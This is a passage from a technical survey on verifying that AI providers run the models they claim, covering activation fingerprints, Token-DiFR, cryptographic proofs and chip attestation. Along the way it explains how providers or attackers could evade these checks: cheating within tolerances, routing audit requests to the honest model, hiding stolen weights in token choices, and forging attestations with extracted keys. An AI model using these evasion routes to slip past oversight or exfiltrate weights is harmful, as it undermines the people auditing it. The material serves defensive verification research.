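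The second case is the trouble with Anthropic's Claude models described earlier. Karvonen and colleagues describe two of the three faults as one. The stray Thai and Chinese characters came from misconfigured servers. InfoQ reports that this fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. A separate compiler bug disrupted the step that shortlists the most likely tokens, and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The third fault, in request routing, affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause.

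### Noise, thresholds and false alarms

Karvonen and colleagues have the verifier choose between two hypotheses. Either the provider followed the agreed specification (weights, number format, sampling settings and seed) and the discrepancies are rounding noise, or it departed from the specification. The verifier replays the answers and scores each token by how far it differs from the replay. One token is rarely enough evidence, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens and flags the provider if the average S exceeds a threshold τ.

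To choose the threshold τ, the verifier runs the specified model on machines it trusts and looks at the scores that honest runs produce. A lower threshold catches smaller deviations but raises more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a verifier that tests 10,000 sets of answers from honest providers will wrongly flag about 100 of them.

Researchers often summarize a test's performance with the AUC (area under the curve), a single number that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen set of tokens from a deviating provider scores higher than a randomly chosen set from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test with a high AUC can still perform poorly when false alarms have to be rare, so Karvonen and colleagues also report a stricter AUC that counts only false-alarm rates below 1%. On this measure, 0.5 is still chance and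 1 is still perfect.

The threshold also depends on which runs count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues varied the GPU type (A100 or H200), the number of GPUs and the serving software. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, switching from vLLM to Hugging Face's software caused about as large a deviation as storing vLLM's KV cache in FP8, an 8-bit format. They judged this too large to accept as noise and left the Hugging Face runs out of the main analysis for that model. For everyday use, they suggest a shortcut in which the verifier picks a disturbance it will tolerate, such as an FP8 cache, measures its effect and flags anything larger. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing framework based on verifiable computation, is stricter and counts any use of FP8 in place of BF16 as an attack. Even once a deviation has been measured, the customer or inspector has to decide whether it is acceptable.

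### Activation fingerprints

One group of methods compares activations, which change with almost any alteration to the model. Storing them all would take too much space. The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 numbers per token, or about 262 kilobytes for 32 tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 258 bytes by keeping only the 128 largest numbers from each stretch of 32 tokens.

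Rounding affects large activations less than small ones. A small activation is often the difference between two large numbers that nearly cancel, so rounding errors can make up much of it. Ong and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 prompts and compared the activations at the 2,048th token with those from a replay. The exponent (the part of a floating-point number that gives its size) matched in 99.2% of cases among the 64 largest activations and in 91.5% among all 4,096.

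The verifier also needs to know where in the list the 128 values stood, but storing their positions would take more space than storing the values. TOPLOC avoids storing the positions by using a polynomial. Just as one straight line passes through two points, one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through 128 points, and it can be described by 128 two-byte coefficients. The provider fits the polynomial so that its value at each position equals the activation there, and sends the coefficients with a two-byte number used in the encoding. The verifier runs the model on the finished text, finds its own 128 largest activations, and compares them with the polynomial's values at their positions. It rejects the fingerprint if more than 90 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, it compares the remaining digits and rejects the fingerprint if the mean difference is more than 10 units or the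 median is more than 8.

Across three GPU setups, honest runs had a worst average of 6.3 and a worst median of 4, so none failed. TOPLOC distinguished four models every time, and it detected every hidden instruction that Ong and colleagues added to the prompt. It also detected BF16 presented as FP32. But FP8 and BF16 gave such similar results that Ong and colleagues doubt whether the method can separate them reliably unless the provider and verifier use the same hardware and attention software.

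Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, makes use of all the activations. Provider and verifier generate the same random matrix P from a shared seed. It has as many columns as there are activations but only a few rows, for example 8. Each side multiplies its activations by P, and the verifier measures the distance between the two short lists:

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

where a stands for the provider's activations and â for the verifier's. Every number in the short list is a randomly weighted sum of all the activations, so a change anywhere affects all of them. A theorem called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, up to a fixed scale.

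On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999, or 0.985 on the stricter measure. With four tokens, detection was perfect. Detecting an FP8 cache took about 16 tokens. Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. In the hardest test, the provider used A100s and the verifier used H200s. To detect an FP8 cache with an AUC of 0.999 on the stricter measure, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

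### Text that the model did not write

Matching activations show that a text is consistent with the model, but they don't show that the model wrote it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC has this gap, because a provider could write the answer with a small model and use the large one only to compute the fingerprint.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider saves nothing by cheating on fingerprints, since it still has to run the correct model on every token. But that run is a prefill, which costs much less than decoding. Suppose decoding with the small model costs a tenth as much as decoding with the large one, and a prefill with the large model costs a quarter as much as decoding with it. A provider that decodes with the small model and prefills with the large one then spends 35% of what an honest provider would.

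*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a method meant to prevent this. Singh works for Inference.net, a company that rents computing from up to 10,000 GPUs that other people own. The GPU's owner returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position, which take about 25 to 31 bytes per token. The verifier recomputes them at a few random positions in the answer, ten by default, and compares the two sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which converts the largest gap between two cumulative distributions into a p-value between 0 and 1. LOGIC accepts values of at least 0.95. Operators who honestly ran a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored above 0.999, while those who substituted an FP8 version scored about 0.15 and those who substituted a 1-billion-parameter model scored about 0.006.

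A threshold of 0.95 would be strange in ordinary uses of the test, because two independent samples from the same source would give a p-value below it 95% of the time. It works here because both sides compute probabilities for the same text, so their numbers are almost identical when the run is honest. This makes the p-value a similarity score, and it does not give a false-alarm rate.

TOPLOC takes fingerprints throughout the answer, not only in the prefill phase as Singh writes. Singh also writes that LOGIC, which samples from the answer itself, detects an operator who switches to a smaller model for decode. This is true if the operator reports the smaller model's own probabilities. But an operator could run the smaller model's text through the large model and report the large model's probabilities, which would match. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues put LOGIC in the same class as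 TOPLOC.

These methods also miss faults in the sampling step. If a bug like the one in Anthropic's compiler drops the most probable token after a correct forward pass, the activations for the resulting text are still correct.

### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR, published in November 2025, to check sampling as well. The method builds on the seed check described earlier, in which the verifier recomputes each candidate token's total, ℓ + T · g. Instead of only noting whether the claimed token has the highest total, the verifier measures how far it falls short:

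gap = (highest total) − (total of the claimed token)

Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.30 for token A, 5.29 for B and 2.30 for C. If the provider claims A, the gap is 0. If it claims B, the gap is 0.01, and a tiny rounding difference could have put B ahead. If it claims C, the gap is 3.00, which is suspicious because rounding would have had to shift the totals by that much.

In honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was below 0.2 for 99.9% of tokens and below 2 for 99.99%. With 4-bit weights, the gap was above 1 for 1% of tokens. A gap of 3 is very unusual in an honest run, but a single gap that large doesn't prove the run was dishonest, so the verifier averages over many tokens.

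These figures leave out tokens with an infinite gap. Sampling rules usually discard the least likely tokens, and the gap is infinite when the provider's token is one that the verifier has discarded. This happens occasionally, and with Llama it affected about one in 2,000 tokens from honest providers. The verifier caps such gaps so that a few of them don't dominate the average. The best cap depends on the fault. A fairly low cap suits quantization, which makes many small changes, while a higher one suits rare bugs. Choosing the cap well can cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

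The agreement rate of over 98% mentioned earlier holds for most comparisons between honest runs, but with Qwen3-30B-A3B it fell to 97% when a single A100 generated the text and to 95% with Hugging Face's software. Other work also suggests that differences between honest runs are rare. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that batching changed only 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens at temperature 0 in five models.

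Counting matches is a poor test on its own, because one token is far ahead at most positions and even a wrong setup will choose it. With 4-bit weights, 92% to 93% of tokens still matched, and with the wrong seed 76% to 85% did. The size of the gaps provides much more information. The table gives the stricter AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested:

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
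|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's main claim is that 4-bit weights can be detected within 300 tokens with an ordinary AUC above 0.999. A verifier that must avoid false alarms needs closer to 1,000 tokens, which is still only a few pages of text.

The test could not detect the temperature change at all when the honest runs came from both A100s and H200s. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 multiplies the random numbers by 1.1, which changes the choice only when two tokens are close. The 99.9th percentile of the resulting gaps was 0.21 on an H200, compared with 4.02 for honest answers from a single A100. A threshold loose enough to accept the A100's honest answers therefore also accepts the wrong temperature. When provider and verifier used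 the same GPUs and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

A simpler score, cross-entropy, did detect the temperature change across GPUs. It measures how unlikely the claimed tokens are on average according to the verifier's model, and it needs no seed. But it takes five to ten times as many tokens to detect some faults, such as quantization. A provider can also hide quantization from this test by lowering the temperature, which makes the text more likely on average and offsets the slight decrease that quantization causes. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature to cancel that decrease, cross-entropy did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. They recommend using several scores side by side.

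Token-DiFR requires the provider only to use and disclose the seed. A verifier can apply it later to any logged request, as Karvonen and colleagues point out in the version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They have not tested it with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up serving in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. In the variant they analyse, the server would also have to record how it produced each token.

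### Tests that need only API access

A customer usually can't get fingerprints or seeds from a provider and sees only the text returned through the API, the interface for sending requests. Karvonen and colleagues describe two tests for this situation, both of which check whether the provider's answers come from the same distribution as those of a trusted copy.

In *Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, the tester collects many answers to the same prompts from the provider and from the trusted copy, then pairs up answers and counts the positions where they differ. If both sources run the same model, two answers from different sources should be about as alike as two from the same source. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which proposes a similar test, reports that Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and that 11 did not match the published weights.

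In the rank-based uniformity test, by Zhu and colleagues, the tester collects one answer to each prompt from the provider and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. The tester scores them all with the local copy and notes where the provider's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to rank anywhere, so over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. The tester needs the weights but not the provider's cooperation.

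Without a seed, many different answers are acceptable, so these tests need more data and miss small changes. Zhu and colleagues could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals, whereas Token-DiFR can within a few thousand tokens. Small models can also be harder to check. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied a simple text classifier to the answers that Gao and colleagues had collected. It detected 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing with the 8-billion-parameter model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) had the provider release summaries for the verifier to check, but its test still caught an 8-bit version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model only 4% to 45% of the time, depending on the subject, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

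A dishonest provider can also try to guess which requests are audits, send those to the proper model and answer the rest with a cheaper one, as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes. Auditors can make their requests harder to spot by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried Token-DiFR on five companies that served Llama-3.1-8B. They ran it at temperature 0, where it needs no seed, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens of answers per company. Groq's answers were close to those of the BF16 reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an FP8 version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The test can show that a provider isn't running the reference setup, but finding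 out why takes further investigation.

### A limit on hidden information

The same scores can limit how much information someone could smuggle out in a model's answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who has taken over a company's servers and wants to steal the weights by hiding them, a little at a time, in ordinary replies. The attacker can use the choice of words as a code if nobody checks the replies. But the seed fixes almost every choice, so a verifier who knows it leaves the attacker few choices to use.

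The verifier accepts a set of tokens Aₜ at each position t. A token that passes can carry at most log₂|Aₜ| bits, where |Aₜ| is the number of tokens in the set, whatever code the attacker uses. A position therefore carries no hidden information if only one token is acceptable, and at most one bit if two are. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding noise made more than one token acceptable at only about 2% of positions. If each of those positions had two acceptable tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens could hide about 20 bits.

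The paper calculates that, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who wants to avoid detection can use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of about one. The paper is inconsistent about the false-alarm rate, giving it as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. For every million tokens checked, the first rate allows up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100.

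The limit holds only if the verifier's machine is secure, the logs are tamper-proof, and the attacker can neither predict which answers the verifier will check nor send data another way, such as through the timing of messages. Rinberg and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could find prompts that produce more undecided positions. The method also offers no protection if the model outputs its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because a replay would produce the same text.

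### What a tolerance lets through

A check that tolerates numerical noise can miss real faults whose effects are smaller than the noise. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, showed this with models that multiply 8-bit integers. Integer sums are exact in any order, so two correct kernels can differ only when they rescale the sum and round it. Chen introduced five faults into that stage and checked the results with a tolerance of one rounding step, the smallest that allows for differences between correct kernels. Four of the five faults went undetected in every test because they never changed a result by more than one rounding step.

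To fix this, Chen restricts the scaling factors to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two normally causes no rounding, so two correct kernels must agree exactly and the verifier needs no tolerance at this step. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, two widely used kernels agreed exactly in 8 of 196 layers before the change and in all 196 after it. Across three model sizes, the effect on how well the model predicted text ranged from 0.28% better to 0.48% worse.

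Averaging can also hide tampering. When Token-DiFR pools 5,000 or 10,000 tokens, it tests the set as a whole and can't verify any single answer. It will catch a provider that degrades every answer a little, but it may miss one that tampers with only a few, because the average can stay below the threshold.

Cankaya argues that statistical tests can limit how much a covert adversary can do undetected but can never reduce it to zero, and that recording the conditions of each run makes these tests unnecessary. The check then either passes or fails. The fingerprint can be an ordinary hash of the last layer's activations at the last token, because any difference that reaches those activations will change the hash.

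Karvonen and colleagues accept that exact comparison is simple when the model, software and chip are fixed. But they expect statistical tests to remain necessary, because real providers use different chips, their own kernels and various serving programs, and customers want to compare providers that have no setup in common. Cankaya's approach partly solves this problem, since each provider needs to record only its own setup. But the verifier would still need a copy of every provider's software and either the same chips or an emulator for them. A company that competes on the speed of its kernels has little reason to give them to customers.

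Whether to require an exact match depends on what the verifier can demand. An inspector with a legal right to the software and records should insist on exact replay, because a state with something to hide will look for ways to cheat within any tolerance. A customer checking a vendor of Kimi K2 has no such right and mostly needs to catch large, persistent faults. A few thousand tokens and a sensible threshold are enough for that. Both methods require the verifier to run the model, so neither helps someone who isn't allowed to see the weights.

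## Checking a run without repeating it: cryptographic proofs and attesting chips

A company that keeps its weights secret won't give them to a customer or a rival's inspector to rerun the computation. It can instead provide a cryptographic proof, a file that lets the verifier check that the model the company committed to produced the answer. Or it can provide an attestation, a statement signed by the chip about the code it is running. Proofs rely on mathematics but take a great deal of computing. Attestation adds little overhead to a run, but the verifier has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

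### Turning a forward pass into equations

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. This keeps every number small and gives the equations algebraic properties that the proofs depend on. The proof system *Sable* uses p = 2,130,706,433, which fits in 31 bits.

The prover first converts the weights and activations to integers. It then runs the model and keeps every intermediate number. The proof has to show that these numbers satisfy a long list of equations, which specialists call a circuit. Matrix multiplication supplies its own equations, since each output is a sum of products. Rounding takes a little more. To show that 100 divided by 16 and rounded down is 6, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r and shows that

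100 = 16q + r, with r between 0 and 15

Only q = 6 and r = 4 fit. Functions such as the exponential in attention have no short equation, so the designers list each function's inputs and outputs in a public table. The prover then shows that every input-output pair it used appears there. A *Sable* proof for 4,096 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model makes about 108 billion table lookups.

The designers also have to keep the numbers from wrapping round. Modulo 7, the equation 3 × 5 = 1 is true, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1, and a prover could exploit this to pass off a false result as correct. The sums in a language model can come close to the limit. Adding up 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can give about 537 million, and a sum inside attention can reach about a billion. *Sable* therefore attaches bounds to every equation to guarantee that both sides stay below p.

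### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

A verifier with both matrices could check their product by multiplying them again, but for two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices this takes about 69 billion multiplications. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, needs far fewer. A 2-by-2 case shows how it works.

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that the product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. Each matrix then has a simple polynomial that gives its entries when the variables are 0 or 1:

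A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y

B(y, z) = 5 + 2y + z

C(x, z) = 19 + 24x + 3z + 4xz

For example, C(1, 1) = 50, the bottom right entry. The polynomials also have values at other points, and the rule for multiplying matrices holds there too:

C(x, z) = A(x, 0) · B(0, z) + A(x, 1) · B(1, z)

The check has four steps:

1. The verifier picks x and z at random, say x = 3 and z = 2, and works out C(3, 2) = 121 from the claimed product.
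2. The prover sends the polynomial g(y) = A(3, y) · B(y, 2), which is 49 + 21y + 2y². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121.
3. The verifier picks y at random, say y = 5, and works out g(5) = 204.
4. The verifier finds A(3, 5) = 12 and B(5, 2) = 17 and checks that 12 × 17 = 204.

Suppose the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50. C(3, 2) would then be 127. The true g adds up to only 121, so the prover would have to send a false g, such as 52 + 21y + 2y². This passes step 2, because 52 + 75 = 127, but at y = 5 it gives 207, while the verifier finds 204. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most. Real systems draw the random numbers from an enormous set, with about 2¹²⁴ members in *Sable*, so there is practically no chance of drawing a point where the false g matches the true one.

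When the matrices are 4,096 wide, each entry of their product is a sum of 4,096 terms instead of two. The protocol writes y as 12 binary digits and handles one digit per round, so the verifier does 12 small checks and then needs one value of A and one of B.

If A holds activations and B holds weights, the verifier can't compute those two values itself. The value of A becomes a claim about the previous layer's output, which the verifier checks in the same way, layer by layer, back to the prompt. The value of B has to come from the committed weights.

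### Committing to weights that stay hidden

*Sable* uses a commitment to the weights that the prover can open at a single point. A plain hash would also bind the prover, but the verifier would need the whole file to check any value against it. The prover first doubles the length of the list of weights with a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code that makes any two different lists differ in more than half of their positions. It then hashes the extended list in blocks and repeatedly hashes the hashes together until one short hash is left, which it publishes. When the prover later states a value of the weights' polynomial, the verifier checks 153 random positions in the extended list. A false value is overwhelmingly likely to show up as a mismatch because different lists differ in so many positions.

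The prover usually derives the verifier's random numbers from its own messages, so a cheating prover can keep retrying, as Lim and Yong did with their own scheme. Retrying is much less likely to work against a *Sable* proof, because each attempt has at most about one chance in 10³¹ of success. Even 10¹⁸ attempts would have only about one chance in 10¹³ of succeeding.

The prover states combinations of the secret weights, so every proof leaks a little information about them. Zero-knowledge proofs prevent this by adding random masks. *Sable* doesn't yet have these masks, so about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. It suits open models and auditors who are allowed to see the weights. FlashProve, a 2026 system from Anthropic, hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests.

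### What the integer version loses

The integer version of a floating-point model is a slightly different model. *Sable*'s integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter open model, picked the same most likely token as the BF16 original at 86.3% of positions. An ordinary FP8 version matched the original at 95.5%. The integer version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% against 88.6% on school mathematics problems. More than a third of the drop in text-prediction quality came from storing attention's queries and keys in 8 bits. Storing them in 12 bits would increase proving time by an estimated 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384.

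A provider can accept these losses and serve the integer model to its users, but responses would also be slower. On the same 4,096-token job, the integer engine took 1.86 seconds, while an FP8 model in SGLang took about 1.06 seconds.

The provider can also serve the floating-point model but prove the integer version's computation. The two models will sometimes choose different tokens, and Song points out that even an honest provider then can't prove its own answer. These failures also leak information, because they depend on the hidden activations. Proving the chip's floating-point arithmetic exactly would avoid the mismatch, but in one researcher's 2026 experiments with tiny models, it took about ten times as long as proving an integer version.

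### Proving times from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, the proof system zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. ZKTorch (2025), a general tool for producing zero-knowledge proofs of machine-learning models, needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that zkLLM would need 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer. That estimate repeats both steps for every token, but *Sable* reports that zkLLM commits to a model only once and that the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens. If so, proving a finished 2,000-token answer in a single pass would take under 14 minutes.

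The 2026 systems are much faster:

| System | Model size | Text covered | Proving time | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| ZKTorch (2025) | 7 billion | 1 token | 2,646 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds | Yes |
| *Sable* (November 2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |

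*Sable* takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, though part of the gain comes from a newer GPU. Generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, or about 90 times as long as running an FP8 version in SGLang. Proving the 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The proof file is 135 megabytes, and one processor core checks it in about 19 seconds. Song reports an overhead of 71 to 93 times prefill for FlashProve.

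The FlashProve and *Sable* figures are for proofs of different claims. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the given text. *Sable* covers the whole reply, including the random draws and the rule for when to stop. An operator that cut an answer short would fail *Sable*'s check, but under FlashProve the result would pass as a shorter answer.

Independent measurements are still scarce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports rerunning one prover on a 0.27-billion-parameter model at 57 tokens per minute on 24 processor threads, 89% of the published rate.

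The steps that take the most computation in a proof differ from those that take the most in a run, because sumcheck handles matrix multiplication efficiently. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) identifies the non-linear functions and fitting real numbers into modular arithmetic as the most demanding parts of a proof. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs of training, softmax (the step that turns attention scores into weights) took 56% to 64% of proving time on models of one to two billion parameters.

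### Proving a sample in floating point

If a server has to prove only a few of its answers, each proof can take a lot of computation. *IMMACULATE*, published in February 2026, describes an audit based on this idea that lets the server keep its usual floating-point format. The auditor sends requests that look like ordinary traffic. With each answer, the server returns a commitment to the logits behind it, which takes about a kilobyte of storage per token even for the largest open models. The auditor then reveals itself and asks for a proof.

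The proof covers a reference run of the same text in high precision. At each token it compares the probabilities p that the server used with the reference probabilities q:

distance = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If the server gives three candidates probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the reference run gives them 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, the distance is 0.05. The auditor learns nothing about the model except the distances.

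When the server ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama in BF16 as promised, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens. The share rose to 1.7% when the server used FP8 and to 11% when it substituted an 8-billion-parameter model. The test flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed the limit. Because the number of tokens allowed over the limit was set to keep false alarms below one in 100,000, the test caught only 1.3% to 10.3% of FP8 answers, depending on the model and the questions, but 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model. The false-alarm rate is an extrapolation, since the experiments covered only a few thousand requests. With 3,000 audits a day, a server that cheated on a tenth of its requests would have at least a 30% chance of being caught each day and would almost certainly be caught within a month.

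The prototype slowed the server by 1% or less, but for now the auditor has to trust Intel, because the reference run is done inside a protected environment on an Intel processor rather than proved cryptographically. That run is 400 to 900 times slower than on the GPU. A cryptographic version would have to prove a high-precision run, which the integer systems don't do. *IMMACULATE* also assumes that the server cheats to save money and does so on at least 10% of requests, and neither assumption would hold for a state hiding one important computation.

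For each answer, the server in Song's design records the numbers that pass between blocks of the model. It later proves, for a random selection of those blocks, that the output lies within the rounding error allowed for that operation. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed matrix blocks failed. One proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 450 seconds.

However, at the default settings, a server can skip just under half of the computation without being caught. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times the work. The rounding tolerance also lets a server ignore earlier words that receive very little attention. For texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, Song measured the largest possible saving from this at 19% to 55% of the computation, depending on the length and on how much the proof covers.

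### Is a million-fold overhead tolerable?

In 2026, people working on verification debated online whether proofs needed to be efficient. One researcher had found, in tests only on tiny models, that proving a single token took more than a million times as long as the forward pass. A data center that set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs could still prove one token in a billion. A verifier that picked those tokens at random could expect to miss roughly a billion false tokens before catching one. The researcher thought this acceptable, because a billion tokens can carry only a few gigabytes of hidden information.

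Others replied that a proof starting from the text has to cover every earlier token, so with an average context of 10,000 tokens it takes about 10,000 times as much work. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found a mild version of this effect with GPT-2, where going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied proving time by about 1.8. The growth is steeper at realistic lengths, where *Sable* took 4.3 times as long for 16,384 tokens as for 4,096.

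The researcher's answer was to prove one decode step at a time. Each step takes the KV cache and the latest token, and produces a new token and a new cache entry. If the prover publishes hashes of all cache entries, the verifier can pick a step and ask for a proof of that step alone. But a false step could hide information in the cache entry as well as in the token. An entry for a large model takes up about 30 kilobytes, so a billion false steps could carry 30 terabytes, 30 times the size of the one-terabyte model that Rinberg and colleagues worried about. Cache entries normally stay inside the data center, so the risk is greatest under an agreement that forbids racks of chips from training a model together.

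The newest systems make the question less pressing. If a proof takes 50 times as much computing as the run, 0.1% of a data center's computing would cover one token in 50,000, context included. But the mismatch between integer and floating-point models remains. The same researcher estimated that a server that runs one and proves the other can exploit near-ties to hide about 0.3 bits per token, roughly a tenth of what the text could carry.

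### Circuits that accept false answers

A proof shows that the circuit's equations hold, but a programmer may have left out one that was needed. In the rounding example, suppose the circuit lacks the rule that r must lie between 0 and 15. Then q = 5 and r = 20 also satisfy 100 = 16q + r, and so do q = 0 and r = 100. The prover can then use any quotient, and the proof will pass. Specialists call such a circuit under-constrained. Runs by an honest prover don't reveal the problem, because the correct answer also passes.

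*Sable* uses a lookup method that counts how often the prover uses each row of the table. These counts are also modulo p, so a false entry used exactly p times would look as if it had never been used. The 108 billion lookups for 4,096 tokens far exceed p, so the system splits them into 103 groups, each with fewer than p lookups. Two extra range checks per layer were also added during development because numbers could otherwise have wrapped.

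Designers guard against such faults by proving that each group of equations has exactly one solution, and by feeding the verifier forged data to test whether it rejects the data. Some also have a computer check the mathematics. Anthropic used the proof checker Lean to do this for FlashProve's protocol, but only tested the programs that implement it. Anyone relying on the verifier therefore has to trust whoever reviewed the equations and the code.

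### Attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the people who run it. On current server processors it can hold a whole virtual machine. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, describe such a system with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The verifier checks it roughly as follows:

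1. When the environment starts, the processor hashes the initial software and its configuration. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
2. The software inside checks the GPU and, if the GPU passes, extends the protected area to it.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so the prover can't reuse an old statement.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a private key that derives from secrets inside the chip.
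5. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signature back to the chip maker, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
6. The two sides open an encrypted connection that ends inside the environment, so the verifier knows that it is dealing with the machine that signed.

The GPU has similar features. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that NVIDIA fuses keys into each H100 during manufacture and that the chip checks the signature on its firmware when it starts.

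A protected run costs little more than an ordinary one. *IMMACULATE* cites an overhead of about 20% on the H100.

### What the signature covers

The measurement describes the software at start-up, but a server usually loads the weights later. To attest to the weights, the measured program has to hash them as it loads them and include the hash in a signed statement. It has to do the same with each input and output. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found research designs for certificates that bind an output to its input, weights and configuration, but no company that offered them in September 2026.

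The verifier also has to know what the measured software does. Shiina and colleagues note that a protected environment doesn't by itself stop a program from sending data over the network or writing it to disk. Their own system logs everything that leaves the environment. But a provider could run two copies of the logging program, record a disclosure in one and show the user the other. Both copies would pass attestation because the software is identical. To prevent this, the system gives each log its own key and ties the model server to one of them.

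Attestation doesn't catch unintentional faults either. It would miss a compiler bug like the one that disrupted Anthropic's sampling, because the server would be running exactly the software on the list.

Coverage of large systems is improving. NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin racks would protect all 72 of their GPUs together. Ansari wrote in April that GPU protection did not yet extend to workloads on several GPUs, but relied on an older source. Seventy-two GPUs are enough to serve a very large model, but frontier training runs use thousands of chips.

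Few customers can use these methods yet. Ansari examined Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI and found that none offered attested inference through its API, although the necessary hardware was on the market. Microsoft has a confidential inference service on Azure, and Shiina and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic are working on similar services. Song adds that attestation on NVIDIA's GPUs doesn't cover models running on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

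### Trusting the chip and its maker

Attestation fails if someone extracts a signing key, because a machine with no protection can then produce validly signed statements. Researchers have broken protected environments many times. Ansari lists attacks on Intel's SGX, an earlier design. Some exploited side channels (traces such as timing), and others induced faults in the processor.

In 2025, several academic groups published physical attacks on newer systems. They placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory, which let them observe or alter the encrypted traffic. Some groups recovered attestation keys and used them to forge statements. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist an attacker with physical access to the memory connections.

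That is a reasonable limit for a cloud customer, who relies on the cloud company to guard the building. Under an international agreement, the inspected party guards the building. It can open the servers, take as long as it likes and use a state's resources. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, including attestation and zero-knowledge proofs, and found none adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

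Both sides also have to trust the chip maker, which issues the certificates and could sign a false statement, or be forced to by its government. China might suspect NVIDIA of helping an American data center cheat, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese manufacturer. Neither country could check this by inspecting a finished chip, because it has billions of transistors.

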